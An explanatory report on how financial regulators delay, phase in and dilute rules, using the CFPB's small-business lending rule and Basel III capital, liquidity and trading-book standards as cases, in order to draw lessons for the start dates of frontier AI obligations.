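# What delayed and phased-in financial rules predict for frontier AI obligations

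## Why new rules start late, and how firms respond to a start date

After a regulator adopts a financial rule, banks, lenders and listed companies usually have months or years until the compliance date, when the regulator can start enforcing it. Before then, regulators may move the date, narrow the rule or drop it. Some rules keep tightening in steps after the compliance date.

Legislators must now decide when frontier AI obligations take effect. These are legal duties on the developers of the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as assessing severe risks, reporting incidents or admitting outside testers. Some people want a late start because standards and tests are unfinished, but supporters of an early start reply that the models may be far more capable by the time a delayed duty begins. The European Union has already changed some of the dates in its AI Act.

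### From statute to enforcement

In 2010, the US Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act, a financial reform law. Section 1071 of the act directs the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency for consumer finance, to make lenders collect and report data on credit applications from small businesses. Lenders must begin on January 1, 2028.

A statute like this puts no duty on a lender until the agency writes a rule, and the agency may be slow to write it. The CFPB asked for information in 2017, convened a small-business panel in 2020, proposed a rule in 2021 and adopted a final one in May 2023, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's summary, *CFPB Final Rule Narrows Small Business Lending Data Collection Requirements*. Agencies can have legitimate reasons to wait. Law & Liberty's *Regulate Now, Obey the Law Later* discusses work by the legal scholars Cass Sunstein and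 Adrian Vermeule, who list scarce resources, other priorities, missing information and worries about the economy. It is hard to allow such delays without also letting agencies keep a whole statute from taking effect.

Harvard EELP's *A Step-by-Step Guide to Agency Rulemaking and Rule Rollbacks* (2025) describes the steps an agency must follow once it starts a rule. The agency publishes a proposal, takes public comments, usually for 30 to 90 days, and must answer the significant ones. A White House office reviews any rule likely to affect the economy by $100 million or more, both before the proposal and before the final text.

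Commenting on a draft rule gives firms a formal chance to ask for a later start date or lighter requirements. *Participatory Inequality* (2024), by Jacob Waggoner, Susan Webb Yackee and colleagues, analysed more than 260,000 comments on draft Dodd-Frank rules and found that wealthier organisations took part more often and succeeded more often in changing the content. Carpenter and Libgober estimate that banks that commented gained $3.2 billion to $7 billion in extra stock-market returns, according to Equitable Growth's summary of their research, *Can the financial benefit of lobbying be quantified?* That estimate covers everything the banks may have won by commenting, so it doesn't isolate the value of delay.

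A rule must wait at least 30 days after publication before it takes effect, or 60 days if it is major. Congress can use the time to disapprove a major rule, which also stops the agency from reissuing anything substantially similar. Energy Department officials told Congress's audit office, GAO, that they allow 75 days for some major rules so that Congress has time to process them. A change of president can fall within these periods, and incoming administrations tell agencies to postpone published rules that have not yet taken effect. Some postponements are trivial, such as the Department of Transportation's (2021) delay of a rule about its own rulemaking procedures until March 21 of that year. Others lead to withdrawal. The Regulatory Group (2017), a consultancy, described ten published rules that agencies delayed and then withdrew after a change of administration, seven of them with an immediate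 replacement.

A rule can take effect before firms have to comply with it. The CFPB's notice of its latest section 1071 rule gives June 30, 2026 as the effective date, when the text enters the regulations, and January 1, 2028 as the compliance date. The 2023 version never reached its original compliance dates. Courts in three jurisdictions suspended them for some lenders, as the trade association America's Credit Unions reported in *CFPB finalizes extended compliance dates for small business lending data rule*. In June 2025 the CFPB extended the dates through an interim final rule, which takes effect on publication and which an agency can issue without prior comment if it shows good cause. The CFPB confirmed the extension that October, with July 1, 2026 as the earliest compliance date. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB Officially Extends Compliance Dates for Section 1071 Rule*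 (2025) observed that the extension gave lenders time to prepare and the CFPB time to revisit the rule.

On May 1, 2026, the CFPB released its rewritten rule, which covers fewer lenders and fewer data points, according to Moore & Van Allen's *CFPB Scales Back the Small Business Credit Data Collection Rule*. The rewritten rule took effect one day before the first of the postponed dates. An agency generally has to go through the same steps to change or repeal a rule as to make one, so it is natural for an agency that has changed its mind to postpone the rule quickly and then rewrite it slowly.

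### The vocabulary of delay

"Delay" covers several different things, and they affect firms differently.

| Term | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Transition period | Firms get time between a rule's adoption and its compliance date to prepare | The 20 months between the CFPB's May 2026 rule and January 2028 |
| Phase-in | A rule tightens in steps, or reaches more firms over time, on a schedule fixed in advance | The 2023 rule's separate dates for different tiers of lenders |
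| Postponement | A regulator or legislature moves a compliance date it had already set | The CFPB's 2025 extension |
| Stop-the-clock measure | A short law postpones compliance dates while legislators renegotiate the rule itself | The European Union's 2025 law on sustainability reporting |
| Legacy exemption | Assets, contracts or products older than the rule stay outside it, for a time or for good | A product ban that binds only new manufacturers |
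| Non-enforcement | The date arrives, but the regulator does not act against firms that miss it | A supervisor that announces it will bring no cases in the first year |

Firms can plan around a transition period or a phase-in because they know the schedule when they make their decisions. Louis Kaplow, a Harvard law professor, builds his economic analysis of legal change on this point in *Transition Policy* (2003), arguing that a future change everyone expects with certainty creates no gain or loss of the kind that calls for relief. When reform is uncertain, a shift in its probability can raise or lower the value of an investment even though no law has changed. Postponing a rule therefore changes what firms believe about the next date as well as their schedules.

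Delaying a badly designed rule does not fix it. When the economist Mario Draghi called for a pause on the EU's AI Act, the law professor Thibault Schrepel replied in The Regulatory Review's *Pauses Will Not Fix the European Union's AI Act* that a pause won't help unless the law also gains ways to adjust to experience. That is an argument for renegotiating the law during the pause, which is also what opponents of a rule hope for.

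### The arguments over transition periods

A transition period gives firms time to prepare for a new rule. A lender that has to report new data needs software, trained staff and trial runs. The CFPB's 2025 extension allowed lenders to start collecting demographic data 12 months before their compliance date to test their systems. Regulators often finish the technical standards after the main rule, and until then firms do not know exactly what to build. Spreading the work over several budget years also tends to cost less than rushing it.

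Legacy exemptions can also be justified. Steven Shavell, in *On Optimal Legal Change, Past Behavior, and Grandfathering*, notes that adjusting to a new rule costs money, while the public gains only the new rule's added benefit over past compliance. When that added benefit is small, it can be better to let those who followed the old rule continue as they are. Lawmakers may also learn something by waiting. Parisi, Fon and Ghei (2004), in *The Value of Waiting in Lawmaking*, treat a law as a partly irreversible investment with uncertain benefits. Delay then has a value, which they weigh against the benefits lost by waiting.

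Kaplow (1986), the best-known sceptic of transition relief, argued in *An Economic Analysis of Legal Transitions* that the risk of a change in the law resembles other business risks, and that markets generally handle it more efficiently than government relief does. His later paper draws a comparison with floods. If the government compensates people whose houses flood, people build too much on flood plains. Likewise, if it spares manufacturers the losses from a ban on dangerous products, they invest too much in products that may turn out to be dangerous. He adds that delay lets the harm continue in the meantime, and that firms may rush to make new investments before the rule begins. For the same amount of relief, he therefore ranks compensation first, because it lets the rule start at once, then a legacy exemption, because the rule still covers new activity, and delay last.

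In many cases, he also prefers applying a rule partially at once to applying it fully later, because the last steps toward full strictness usually add the least benefit. If the net benefit of each further step falls steadily to zero at full strictness, a rule applied at once at 90% strictness keeps 99% of the net benefit. A delay that gives existing investors 10% protection loses roughly 10% of the net benefit.

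All of this assumes that the reform is good, as Kaplow acknowledges. He adds that the ideal delay for a harmful reform would be infinite. His argument mainly concerns losses from past investments. It is weaker when a transition period lowers the total cost of compliance, as it does when firms would otherwise rush to build systems from an unfinished standard.

Delaying a reform to give relief to those it hurts can overcome opposition that would otherwise defeat it. But Kaplow doubts that this helps only good reforms, and the expectation of relief makes lobbying for special treatment more attractive. Gersen and Posner (2007) argue in *Timing Rules and Legal Institutions* that the timing of a law can matter as much as its content, because it determines when costs and benefits fall and so which groups gain. A late start favours those who bear the costs and gives them a second chance to defeat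 or weaken the rule, for example after a court ruling or an election, both of which the section 1071 lenders had. Fagan and Levmore (2017) warn that lawmakers may also use deferral to put costs on other people.

### A simple model of preparation

A transition period helps only if firms use it to prepare. Fagan and Khan's *Optimal Legal Moments and Stabilization Rules* models this choice formally. Lawmakers announce when a protective measure will start, and citizens then decide how much to spend on precautions that make the measure work better. A crisis arrives at a random time, and the precautions help only if it comes after the start date. Citizens add precautions until the cost of a little more equals the discounted loss it is expected to prevent. A later start date makes it less likely that the crisis will come after the measure begins, so citizens prepare less.

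That result depends on the model's assumptions that citizens and lawmakers want the same thing and that nobody doubts the announced date. These assumptions fit financial regulation poorly, because firms facing a costly rule often want it gone and have seen dates move.

A cruder model includes the firm's doubt that the date will hold. Suppose that preparing early costs a firm 10. If it waits and the date holds, it must prepare in a rush, which costs 16. If it waits and the regulator drops the rule, it pays nothing. Let *p*, the date's credibility, be the firm's estimate of the chance that the date will hold. Waiting costs 16 × *p* on average, so preparing early is cheaper only when *p* is above 10/16, or 62.5%.

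The threshold is the cost of early preparation divided by the cost of a rush. If early preparation costs 10 and a rush costs 12, the firm needs to be more than 83% sure that the date will hold before it starts early. If a rush costs 40, a 25% chance is enough. A firm can therefore reasonably wait even when it thinks the date will probably hold.

One postponement can be enough to make a company wait rather than prepare. A company might think there are two types of regulator, a firm one that keeps 90% of its dates and a yielding one that keeps 30%, and start out 80% confident that it faces the firm type. It then gives the date a 78% chance of holding. Waiting would cost 12.5 on average, which is more than preparing would, so it prepares. If the regulator then postpones, which a yielding regulator is seven times as likely to do, Bayes' rule lowers the company's confidence that it faces the firm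 type from 80% to 36%. It gives the next date only a 52% chance, and the average cost of waiting falls to 8.3, which is less than the cost of preparing, so it waits. Kaplow similarly argues that people stop listening to a government's promises if it keeps delivering something else.

The model leaves out several things that push firms towards early work, including fines. If rushed work fails a quarter of the time and each failure brings a fine of 12, the average cost of rushing to meet the date rises to 19 and the threshold falls to 53%. Reputation and investors can matter as much. If customers or shareholders reward early preparation by an amount worth 3 to the firm, whatever happens to the rule, the threshold drops to 44% even without fines.

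A firm that prepares while its rivals wait bears a cost that they avoid if the rule is dropped. If many firms wait, the industry won't be ready by the compliance date, which is an argument for postponing it. Firms that doubt the date can therefore help cause the delay they expected. But once most firms have spent the money, they gain little from further delay, and some will want the date to hold so that their slower rivals have to pay as well.

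Firms also have reason to wait because a rule may be weakened before it takes effect. Steptoe's *CFPB Substantially Scales Back Section 1071 Small Business Lending Rule* reports that the 2026 rule covers only lenders that make at least 1,000 of the relevant small-business loans in each of 2026 and 2027. A smaller lender that had its systems ready on time for the 2023 rule spent money on a duty it no longer has.

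### Four outcomes

Eventual compliance means that firms end up doing what the rule first required, so the measure has to be the original content and the original date. There are four possible outcomes:

- Met as written: firms satisfy the original requirements by the original date.
- Met late: they satisfy the original requirements, but only after a postponement or a period of non-enforcement.
- Met after dilution: they comply with a weaker or narrower version, whether on time or late.
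- Abandoned: the regulator or legislature drops the requirement, or leaves it on the books without ever applying it.

One rule can have different outcomes for different firms. If the larger lenders report their data from 2028, they will have complied with a diluted version of the section 1071 rule. The CFPB has abandoned the rule for the lenders that the 2026 version leaves out.

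## Basel III's first capital rules, which most large banks met early

After the 2007–09 financial crisis, the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and supervisors from 27 countries, agreed on new bank standards, known as Basel III. The committee can't bind banks directly, so each member country writes the standards into its own law. The 2010 agreement gave banks until 2019 to build up more capital, and large banks as a group had done so by the end of 2014. The agreement also included a liquidity rule, which the committee loosened before the rule took effect.

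### What a capital ratio measures

A bank's capital is the shareholders' money that absorbs losses before depositors and other creditors lose anything. A bank might have assets of 1,000: 190 in government bonds, 400 in mortgages, 400 in loans to companies and 10 in goodwill, which is the amount it paid for another business above the value of that business's net assets. It owes 960 to depositors and bondholders. The remaining 40 is its equity, which consists of money shareholders paid in and profits the bank kept.

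Regulators deduct goodwill and some tax assets from a bank's capital, because these assets are worth little when the bank is in trouble. This bank has 10 of goodwill, so 30 of its 40 counts as common equity tier 1 (CET1), the capital that absorbs losses best. Regulators also weight assets by risk. If government bonds have a weight of 0%, mortgages 50% and company loans 100%, the bank has risk-weighted assets of 600. Its CET1 ratio is 30 divided by 600, or 5%.

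To reach 7%, the bank needs 42 of CET1. It could keep 12 of profit, or sell 12 of new shares, and hold the money in government bonds. It could also reduce its deductions, for example by selling the business behind the goodwill, although removing all 10 would only bring the ratio to 6.7%. Or it could cut its company loans by about 171, which would shrink the denominator until 30 is enough but, unlike the other two methods, would take credit away from companies.

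### The 2010 schedule

In September 2010 the committee's governing body raised the CET1 minimum from 2% to 4.5% and added a "capital conservation buffer" of 2.5%. A bank may draw on the buffer in bad times, but it then faces limits on dividends and bonuses that tighten as its capital nears the minimum. The Basel Committee's *Group of Governors and Heads of Supervision announces higher global minimum capital* (2010) set out the following steps.

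| From January 1 | Minimum CET1 | Buffer | Total | Share of the new deductions that applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 3.5% | none | 3.5% | none |
| 2014 | 4.0% | none | 4.0% | 20% |
| 2015 | 4.5% | none | 4.5% | 40% |
| 2016 | 4.5% | 0.625% | 5.125% | 60% |
| 2017 | 4.5% | 1.25% | 5.75% | 80% |
| 2018 | 4.5% | 1.875% | 6.375% | 100% |
| 2019 | 4.5% | 2.5% | 7.0% | 100% |

The biggest global banks also face a surcharge, which took their 2019 totals to between 8% and 9.5%.

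Because the deductions phase in too, a bank has two ratios during the transition. In 2014 the imaginary bank would have deducted only 2 of its 10 in goodwill, if its national rules required no more, and could have reported a ratio of 6.3%. Under the final rules, its ratio would still have been 5%.

Under a legacy exemption in the agreement, capital instruments that no longer qualified lost recognition gradually over ten years. The exemption covered only instruments issued before the announcement, which removed the incentive to rush out old-style instruments before the rules began, a problem that Kaplow associates with delay. The governors also asked banks above the minimum but below 7% to retain earnings and close the gap as soon as they reasonably could, and told national authorities to shorten the transition where appropriate. The dates in the table were therefore the latest ones allowed,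 and the governors hoped that banks would comply earlier.

### When the shortfall closed

The Basel Committee regularly estimated how much more CET1 large banks would need if the final rules applied immediately. It used confidential data from about 100 internationally active banks, each with more than €3 billion of Tier 1 capital, a category that includes CET1 and a few other instruments. The first figures below come from its *Results of the comprehensive quantitative impact study* (2010) and the rest from its *Basel III Monitoring Report* (2015), which includes later revisions.

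| Date | Short of the 4.5% minimum (€ billion) | Short of the 2019 target (€ billion) | Average CET1 ratio under the final rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2009 | 165 | 577 | 5.7% |
| June 2011 | 38.8 | 485.6 | 7.1% |
| December 2011 | 11.9 | 384.1 | 7.7% |
| June 2012 | 3.7 | 197.9 | 8.5% |
| December 2012 | 2.2 | 115.0 | 9.1% |
| June 2013 | 3.3 | 57.5 | 9.5% |
| December 2013 | 0.1 | 15.1 | 10.2% |
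| June 2014 | 0 | 3.9 | 10.8% |
| December 2014 | 0 | 0 | 11.1% |

The sample of banks changed slightly between dates. The target figure for 2009 also leaves out the surcharge on the biggest banks, so the table understates progress between 2009 and 2011.

More than three quarters of the June 2011 gap had closed by the end of 2012, before the first compliance date. By the end of 2014, every large bank in the sample met the full 2019 target, four years early. The Basel Committee's *Basel III Monitoring Report* for June 2015 again found no CET1 shortfall among them. The gap at smaller banks fell from €32.4 billion in June 2011 to €1.5 billion at the end of 2014, when 6% of them were still below the 7% target.

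European banks had the largest shortfall. The European Banking Authority (EBA), an EU agency that ran the same exercise for banks in the EU, put the shortfall of large banks there at €199 billion at the end of 2011, about half of the worldwide figure (EBA 2012). By June 2014 it had fallen to €2.8 billion, according to *EBA publishes results of the Basel III monitoring exercise*, a notice from the Maltese regulator MFSA. The headline of *€1.5 billion Basel III capital shortfall at end of 2014* (2015), from the news agency Agence Europe, indicates that a small shortfall remained at the end of that year.

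### Why banks moved early

Many European banks had much earlier deadlines. In 2011 the EBA ran a stress test that estimated whether each bank would keep a capital ratio of at least 5% through two bad years. The EBA agreed to count capital that banks raised by the end of April, and they raised about €50 billion net between January and April. The new capital reduced the shortfall in the test from €26.8 billion to €2.5 billion.

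That October the EBA went further and told 61 banks to reach 9% on an older measure, core tier 1, by the end of June 2012. The previous requirement was 5%. In the six months before this deadline, the combined shortfall of large banks worldwide against the final Basel standard fell by €186 billion, the biggest half-yearly drop in the series. That total includes many banks outside the EBA's exercise, so the timing doesn't prove that the exercise caused the drop. But for the 61 banks, the June 2012 deadline was much more pressing than the Basel deadline of January 2019.

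Some national authorities may also have sped up compliance, since the 2010 agreement encouraged them to. The committee's totals combine fast and slow countries, so they can't show how much difference this made.

The limits on dividends are a weaker explanation because the buffer that triggers them only began in 2016, though banks may still have wanted to avoid reaching that date with too little capital. In the Basel Committee's data, the same 91 large banks earned €1,054 billion after tax between mid-2011 and the end of 2014 and paid about a third of it in dividends. The share they paid out rose from 29% in 2012 to 38% in 2014, as the shortfall disappeared. This rise is consistent with banks having held back dividends to build capital, but rising profits could also explain it.

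Investors may have pushed banks too. A bank whose ratio would be weak once all the deductions applied might later have to sell new shares or cut its dividend, so someone buying its shares in 2012 had good reason to care about that final ratio. If banks were responding to this concern, their ratios under the final rules should have risen faster than their ratios under the rules in force. Between June 2011 and December 2014, the ratio under the final rules rose from 7.1% to 11.1%, while the ratio under the rules in force rose only from 10.1% to 11.7%. Part of the difference arose because the rules in force were tightening, which held down the ratio measured under them.

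The committee published only aggregate results, so investors could not have used its reports to compare individual banks. The trade publication Banking Day described banks as under pressure even though they had until 2019 to comply (*Global banking system makes progress on Basel III capital targets*), but the evidence that investors drove early compliance is indirect. The case that the EBA's two exercises drove it is stronger, because each had its own threshold and date.

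Banks also prefer to hold more capital than required. Juselius, Marques and Tarashev, economists at central banks and the Bank for International Settlements, call the excess the management buffer. A bank that wants a buffer of two percentage points above the 7% requirement has to aim for 9% by 2019, so it will probably pass 7% well before then.

### How banks raised their ratios

Large banks worldwide mostly added capital. The Basel Committee reports that from June 2011 to December 2014, their Tier 1 capital grew by 54% and their total assets by 12%, while their risk-weighted assets fell by 2%. Banks kept about €700 billion of profit after paying dividends and raised €194 billion of new CET1. Deductions also shrank, from 32% to 18% of CET1 before deductions. That implies a fall from about €960 billion to €685 billion, which would account for roughly a quarter of the growth in CET1.

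*Banks and capital requirements* (Cohen and Scatigna, 2016) reached a similar result for 101 large banks. Most of the rise in capital ratios came from retained earnings, and a smaller part came from lower risk weights. Lending kept growing in real terms on average, but it shrank at European banks. In advanced economies, banks widened the gap between what they charged borrowers and what they paid for funds, so borrowers bore some of the cost of the extra capital.

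None of this shows what the requirements caused, because the economy and the demand for loans were changing at the same time. Gropp, Mosk and colleagues (2019), in *Banks Response to Higher Capital Requirements*, used the EBA's 9% exercise to separate the effect of the requirements from those other changes. In each country, the EBA had chosen banks in order of size until it covered at least half of the national banking sector. A mid-sized bank could therefore be included in one country while a bank of the same size was left out in another. The researchers compared how the included and excluded banks changed.

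Mosk (2018) reports in *Bank Response to Higher Capital Requirements* that the selected banks raised their capital ratios by 1.9 percentage points more than the comparison group. Capital grew by 19% in both groups, but the selected banks also reduced their risk-weighted assets, mainly by cutting exposure to companies and retail customers.

To check that borrowers had not simply wanted less credit, the researchers looked at companies that borrowed from several banks at once through syndicated loans. The selected banks cut their supply of these loans by 17 percentage points relative to the comparison group. At companies that relied heavily on the selected banks, growth was then 4 percentage points lower for assets, 6 for investment and 5 for sales. This slowdown came mainly from unlisted companies, which have fewer other sources of money.

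The researchers favor debt overhang as the explanation. When a bank has a lot of debt, new equity partly benefits its creditors by making their claims safer, so shareholders resist paying for it. Among the selected banks, those with more subordinated debt, which ranks behind other debt in a failure, were more likely to shrink their assets.

Mosk blames the short notice and the use of a ratio as the target. Setting the amount of new capital each bank must raise, as US regulators did in their 2009 stress test, could have reduced the cuts in lending. The contrast with the worldwide figures supports a long phase-in, because a bank with several years can build capital from its profits, while a bank with eight months may have to cut loans. But the exercise took place during a crisis, and no comparable group of banks had to reach 9% over a longer period, so we can't tell from the study how much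 of the damage came from the deadline and how much from the size of the increase.

Some of the improvement in 2012 may not have made banks safer. Gropp, Mosk and colleagues (2024), in *Supranational Rules, National Discretion*, found that the average selected bank raised its capital ratio by 2.02 percentage points between 2010 and 2012. Smaller deductions accounted for 0.80 of this, lower risk-weighted assets for 0.61 and additional equity for 0.60. National authorities had to approve the banks' plans, and some helped their own banks pass, for instance by converting deferred tax assets, which regulators deduct from capital, into government-guaranteed tax credits. The price of insurance against default changed no differently for selected banks than for other banks, so investors did not appear to think the exercise had made the selected banks safer.

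The earlier of the two studies attributes the selected banks' relative gain to lower risk-weighted assets, while the later one finds that without smaller deductions they would have made no material gain over the comparison group. The difference in method, matching in the first and regression in the second, may explain some of the disagreement. On either account, a bank can reach a required ratio early without adding much loss-absorbing equity.

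### The liquidity rule

The 2010 package also introduced the liquidity coverage ratio, which divides a bank's cash and easily sold assets by the net cash it would lose in 30 days of severe stress. A bank that holds 90 and would lose 100 has a ratio of 90%. The committee originally required 100% from January 1, 2015, with no intermediate steps.

Large banks averaged 83% at the end of 2009. By June 2011 the average was 90%, and the Basel Committee (2012) estimated a total shortfall of €1.76 trillion across all the banks in its sample. In September 2012, the Basel Committee (2012) reported that the average had been 91% in December 2011. In both announcements, the committee said it was considering changes, but that these "will not materially change the framework's underlying approach".

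In January 2013 the committee widened the range of assets that count as liquid and lowered some of the outflows banks must assume. It also replaced the single date with a phase-in that started at 60% in 2015 and rose by ten points a year to 100% in 2019. Under the revised definition, large banks averaged 119% at the end of 2012, according to The Global Treasurer's *BIS Basel III Monitoring Shows Reduced Capital Shortfalls*. Banks may have made some real progress that year, but much of the 28-point rise must come from the new definition, because the average had risen only one point in the previous six months.

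The day before the rule started, 85% of the 200 banks in the committee's liquidity sample already met the 100% standard for 2019, and 98% met the 60% standard for 2015. Most banks therefore didn't need the four extra years. However, the rule they met was weaker than the 2010 version. The later data don't show whether they would have met the original rule in 2015, because the committee measured them only against the revised one.

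The committee had some reason to treat liquidity differently. Supervisors had long experience with capital ratios, but the liquidity rule was a new global standard, and in 2010 the committee had announced an observation period and a review clause to deal with unintended consequences. Because of the clause, banks also knew that the rule might change before they had to comply. The committee announced fixed steps for CET1 without a similar clause and kept to them.

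### Whether the capital targets were easy to reach

Early compliance would be less impressive if banks and governments had already bargained the targets down in 2010. There was certainly bargaining. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Basel III Capital Ratios and Transition Periods Set, but Key Questions Remain* (2010), the governors modified the original proposals before approving them in July. Third World Resurgence, a magazine on development issues, reported that Germany alone withheld its agreement until the governors had settled the percentages and the phase-in. So governments as well as banks cared about the timetable, and the governors publicly defended it as a way to protect lending during the recovery. But the governors didn't set the percentages until September, so comparing the July agreement with the original proposals can't show whether lobbying lowered those percentages.

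The size of the original gap is more informative. The average large bank was already at 5.7% at the end of 2009, so the 4.5% minimum was not very demanding. Analysts quoted by Third World Resurgence thought that most US banks already complied with the new standards, while some European banks would need more capital. The full 7% was harder to meet, and the Basel Committee estimated the gap at €577 billion, nearly three times what large banks had earned in 2009.

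Even so, banks had a lot of time. If they had kept earning the €209 billion they made in 2009 and paid out a third of it each year, they would have retained €577 billion in a little over four years. The schedule allowed nine years from the end of 2009, about twice as long. This calculation is rough because the most profitable banks were not necessarily the ones short of capital, and a growing bank needs more capital each year. The 7% target required substantial changes from many banks, especially in Europe, but the generous 2019 deadline makes their early compliance weaker evidence for long phase-ins than it first appears.

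## The final Basel III package, postponed while jurisdictions waited for one another

The 2010 agreement raised the capital that banks need for each unit of risk-weighted assets. In December 2017 the Basel Committee completed Basel III with a package that mainly changed how banks calculate those assets. Its members agreed to start in January 2022 and then moved the date to January 2023, but they started at different times. The EU began applying most of the package in January 2025 and postponed its rules for trading until January 2027. The UK is also due to start applying the package in January 2027. As of December 6, 2026, the US had not adopted a final rule.

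### What the 2017 package changed

Banks calculate risk weights with standard formulas or, if their supervisor agrees, with their own models. Lower risk estimates reduce the capital a bank needs, so banks have reason to prefer optimistic models. The package restricted the use of models and added an "output floor", which prevents a bank's risk-weighted assets from falling below 72.5% of what the standard formulas would give.

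Suppose a bank has risk-weighted assets of 1,000 under the formulas but only 600 under its models. The floor raises the figure to 725. With a CET1 requirement of 7%, the bank needs about 51 of capital instead of 42. The committee phased the floor in over five years, starting at 50%. It also replaced banks' models of operational risk (losses from things like fraud and computer failures) with a standard formula.

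A related standard, the Fundamental Review of the Trading Book (FRTB), covers the shares, bonds and derivatives that banks hold for trading. In the 2008 crisis, many banks had too little capital to absorb losses on these holdings. The committee adopted the FRTB in 2016, found technical problems with it and issued a final version in January 2019.

Under the older method, a bank estimates a threshold that its losses should exceed only 1% of the time. Two portfolios can have the same threshold of 10 million even if losses beyond it average 11 million for one and 40 million for the other. The FRTB instead uses the average loss in the worst cases, so the second portfolio needs more capital. It also requires banks to test their models separately for each trading desk and to hold extra capital for risks that have too few observed prices to model well.

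The committee moved the start date from 2022 to 2023 because of the COVID-19 pandemic, according to the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... amending Regulation (EU) No 575/2013* (2026). By mid-2024, Canada and Japan had implemented the FRTB, but the US had not adopted it or made clear when it would.

### Three American versions

US regulators sort banks with more than $100 billion in assets into four categories. Category I contains the eight banks, known as GSIBs, whose failure would most threaten the global financial system. Category II contains other banks that are very large or do a lot of business abroad. Categories III and IV contain the rest, which are mostly regional banks.

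In July 2023 the Federal Reserve and the two other federal bank regulators proposed applying the new method to all four categories. They planned to start in July 2025 and finish phasing it in three years later. Critics objected that the proposal went beyond the Basel standard, according to *U.S. Banking Agencies Propose New Rules to Reduce Regulatory Capital Requirements* (Haas, Aguggia and colleagues, 2026). Large banks lobbied hard against the extra capital, according to *美联储重大宣布，华尔街迎“利好* in the Chinese newspaper 证券时报 (2026). Their trade groups also ran television advertisements against it.

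Michael Barr, then the Fed's vice chair for supervision, outlined a softer version in September 2024. The agencies never formally proposed it, and a new administration took office in January 2025. In March 2026, under new leadership, they published a third version alongside related proposals to lower the surcharge on GSIBs and revise the standard formulas for smaller banks.

Each version came with estimates of how much it would change the CET1 capital that banks must hold. EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026) gives the 16% and 9% figures below, and the 19% is the agencies' 2023 estimate for the largest banks. The 2026 figures come from a Fed staff memo by Aiken, Barger and colleagues (2026), *Basel III proposal, GSIB surcharge proposal, and standardized approach proposal*.

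| Version | Change in required CET1 | Banks in the estimate | Changes counted | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | +16% | All affected holding companies | Basel III rule | Rules in force in 2023 |
| July 2023 | +19% | Categories I and II | Basel III rule | Rules in force in 2023 |
| September 2024 | +9% | GSIBs only | Basel III rule and surcharge | Rules in force in 2024 |
| March 2026 | +1.4% | Categories I and II | Basel III rule | Rules in force in early 2026 |
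| March 2026 | −2.4% | Categories I and II | Basel III rule and surcharge | Rules in force in early 2026 |
| March 2026 | −4.8% | Categories I and II | Basel III rule, surcharge and stress-test changes | Rules in force in early 2026, with stress-test effects estimated from the 2024 and 2025 tests |

The closest comparison is between 19% and 1.4%, which both describe the effect of the Basel III rule on Category I and II banks. The 4.8% cut includes two other reforms, so comparing it with the 19% increase would be misleading. The 19% and 1.4% estimates start from different requirements and use data from different years, but the gap between them is large enough to show that the agencies weakened the rule a great deal.

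The agencies softened the rule partly by making the 2026 version mandatory only for Category I and II banks, although other banks may opt in. Sullivan & Cromwell's *Bank Regulatory Capital* (2026) describes other changes. The agencies dropped a feature of the 2023 version that could have raised a bank's operational risk requirement if it had a history of large losses. For investment management and similar services, they counted 70% less income and expenses towards operational risk than the Basel standard does. They also gave banks more credit for trading positions that offset one another.

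The Fed's staff defend the result partly by arguing that US stress tests already make large banks hold capital against trading and operational losses. The Basel III rule would raise requirements for these risks and the stress-test changes would lower them by a similar amount, so staff expect the combined requirement to stay roughly the same. Most of the net cut for the biggest banks comes from reducing their surcharge, which staff say has grown faster than the risks it covers. The Federal Reserve (2026) finalised stress-test changes on September 30.

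Barr, who remained on the Fed's board, cast the only vote against the 2026 proposals. He called the reductions "unnecessary and unwise" and said the US could adopt the Basel reforms without materially weakening its framework, according to National Mortgage News' *Basel, G-SIB proposals lower bank capital across the board*. An official put the total reduction in CET1 at $20 billion to $21 billion across all banks, excluding the stress-test changes and a separate change to leverage rules.

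It is hard to say how much of the softening the banks' campaign caused. Barr led the work on both the 2023 version and the softer 2024 outline, so the change of administration can't explain the first retreat. It could explain much of the second, since the new leaders wanted lighter requirements in general. The Fed could also point to the time that had passed. The Federal Reserve's *Open Board Meeting Transcript* (2026) records that the Fed introduced the proposals at the March meeting by noting that almost two decades had gone by since the crisis and that some of the rules might need recalibrating. Had the package started on time, it would not have had to be justified again to new officials so long after the crisis that prompted it.

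### A rule without a date

Unlike the 2023 version, the 2026 Basel III proposal has no start date. The agencies instead asked the public to comment on timing, as the law firm Debevoise (2026) pointed out. But the Fed did propose that the surcharge reduction take effect two calendar quarters after adoption. The biggest banks would therefore have their requirements lowered almost automatically, while the slight increase from Basel III would wait for a further decision.

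The missing date also affects preparation. Banks need new data and calculation systems, above all for trading, and risk managers must compete with other departments for the money to build them. Bautzer and Wilkes (2026), in *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal*, reported that without a deadline, risk teams would struggle to get the resources to begin. This is consistent with the simple model of preparation above, because without a date a firm can't tell when a rush would begin or whether there will be one.

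Michelle Bowman, who succeeded Barr as vice chair for supervision, told Congress on December 1, 2026 that she expected the Fed to finalise the rules that month (Schroeder, 2026, *Bowman*). The Fed then scheduled the vote for December 10, according to *The Fed Votes Thursday on Bank Capital* (Gayed, 2026), an investor newsletter published on December 6. If the Fed adopts the surcharge change at that vote and keeps the proposed timing, the lower surcharge will begin around the middle of 2027.

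### The EU's power to postpone

The EU introduced the FRTB more cautiously than the rest of the package. A 2019 law first required banks to report what their capital requirements would be under the new rules, but not to hold that capital. This let supervisors follow banks' progress while the international standard was still changing. A second law, in force since July 2024, made the FRTB binding from January 1, 2025.

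That second law also amended Article 461a of the Capital Requirements Regulation, the EU's main law on bank capital, to require the Commission to monitor how other countries apply the FRTB. If they deviate significantly, the Commission may postpone the EU's rules by up to two years. It may also amend them for up to three years. It does so through a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states, objects. They have three months to object and can extend this by another three.

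The Commission used up its power to postpone in two steps. In July 2024 it moved the start to January 2026 because the US had no clear timetable, and in June 2025 it moved the start to January 2027. The European Commission's *Commission proposes to postpone by one additional year* (2025) attributes the second postponement to further delays in other major jurisdictions.

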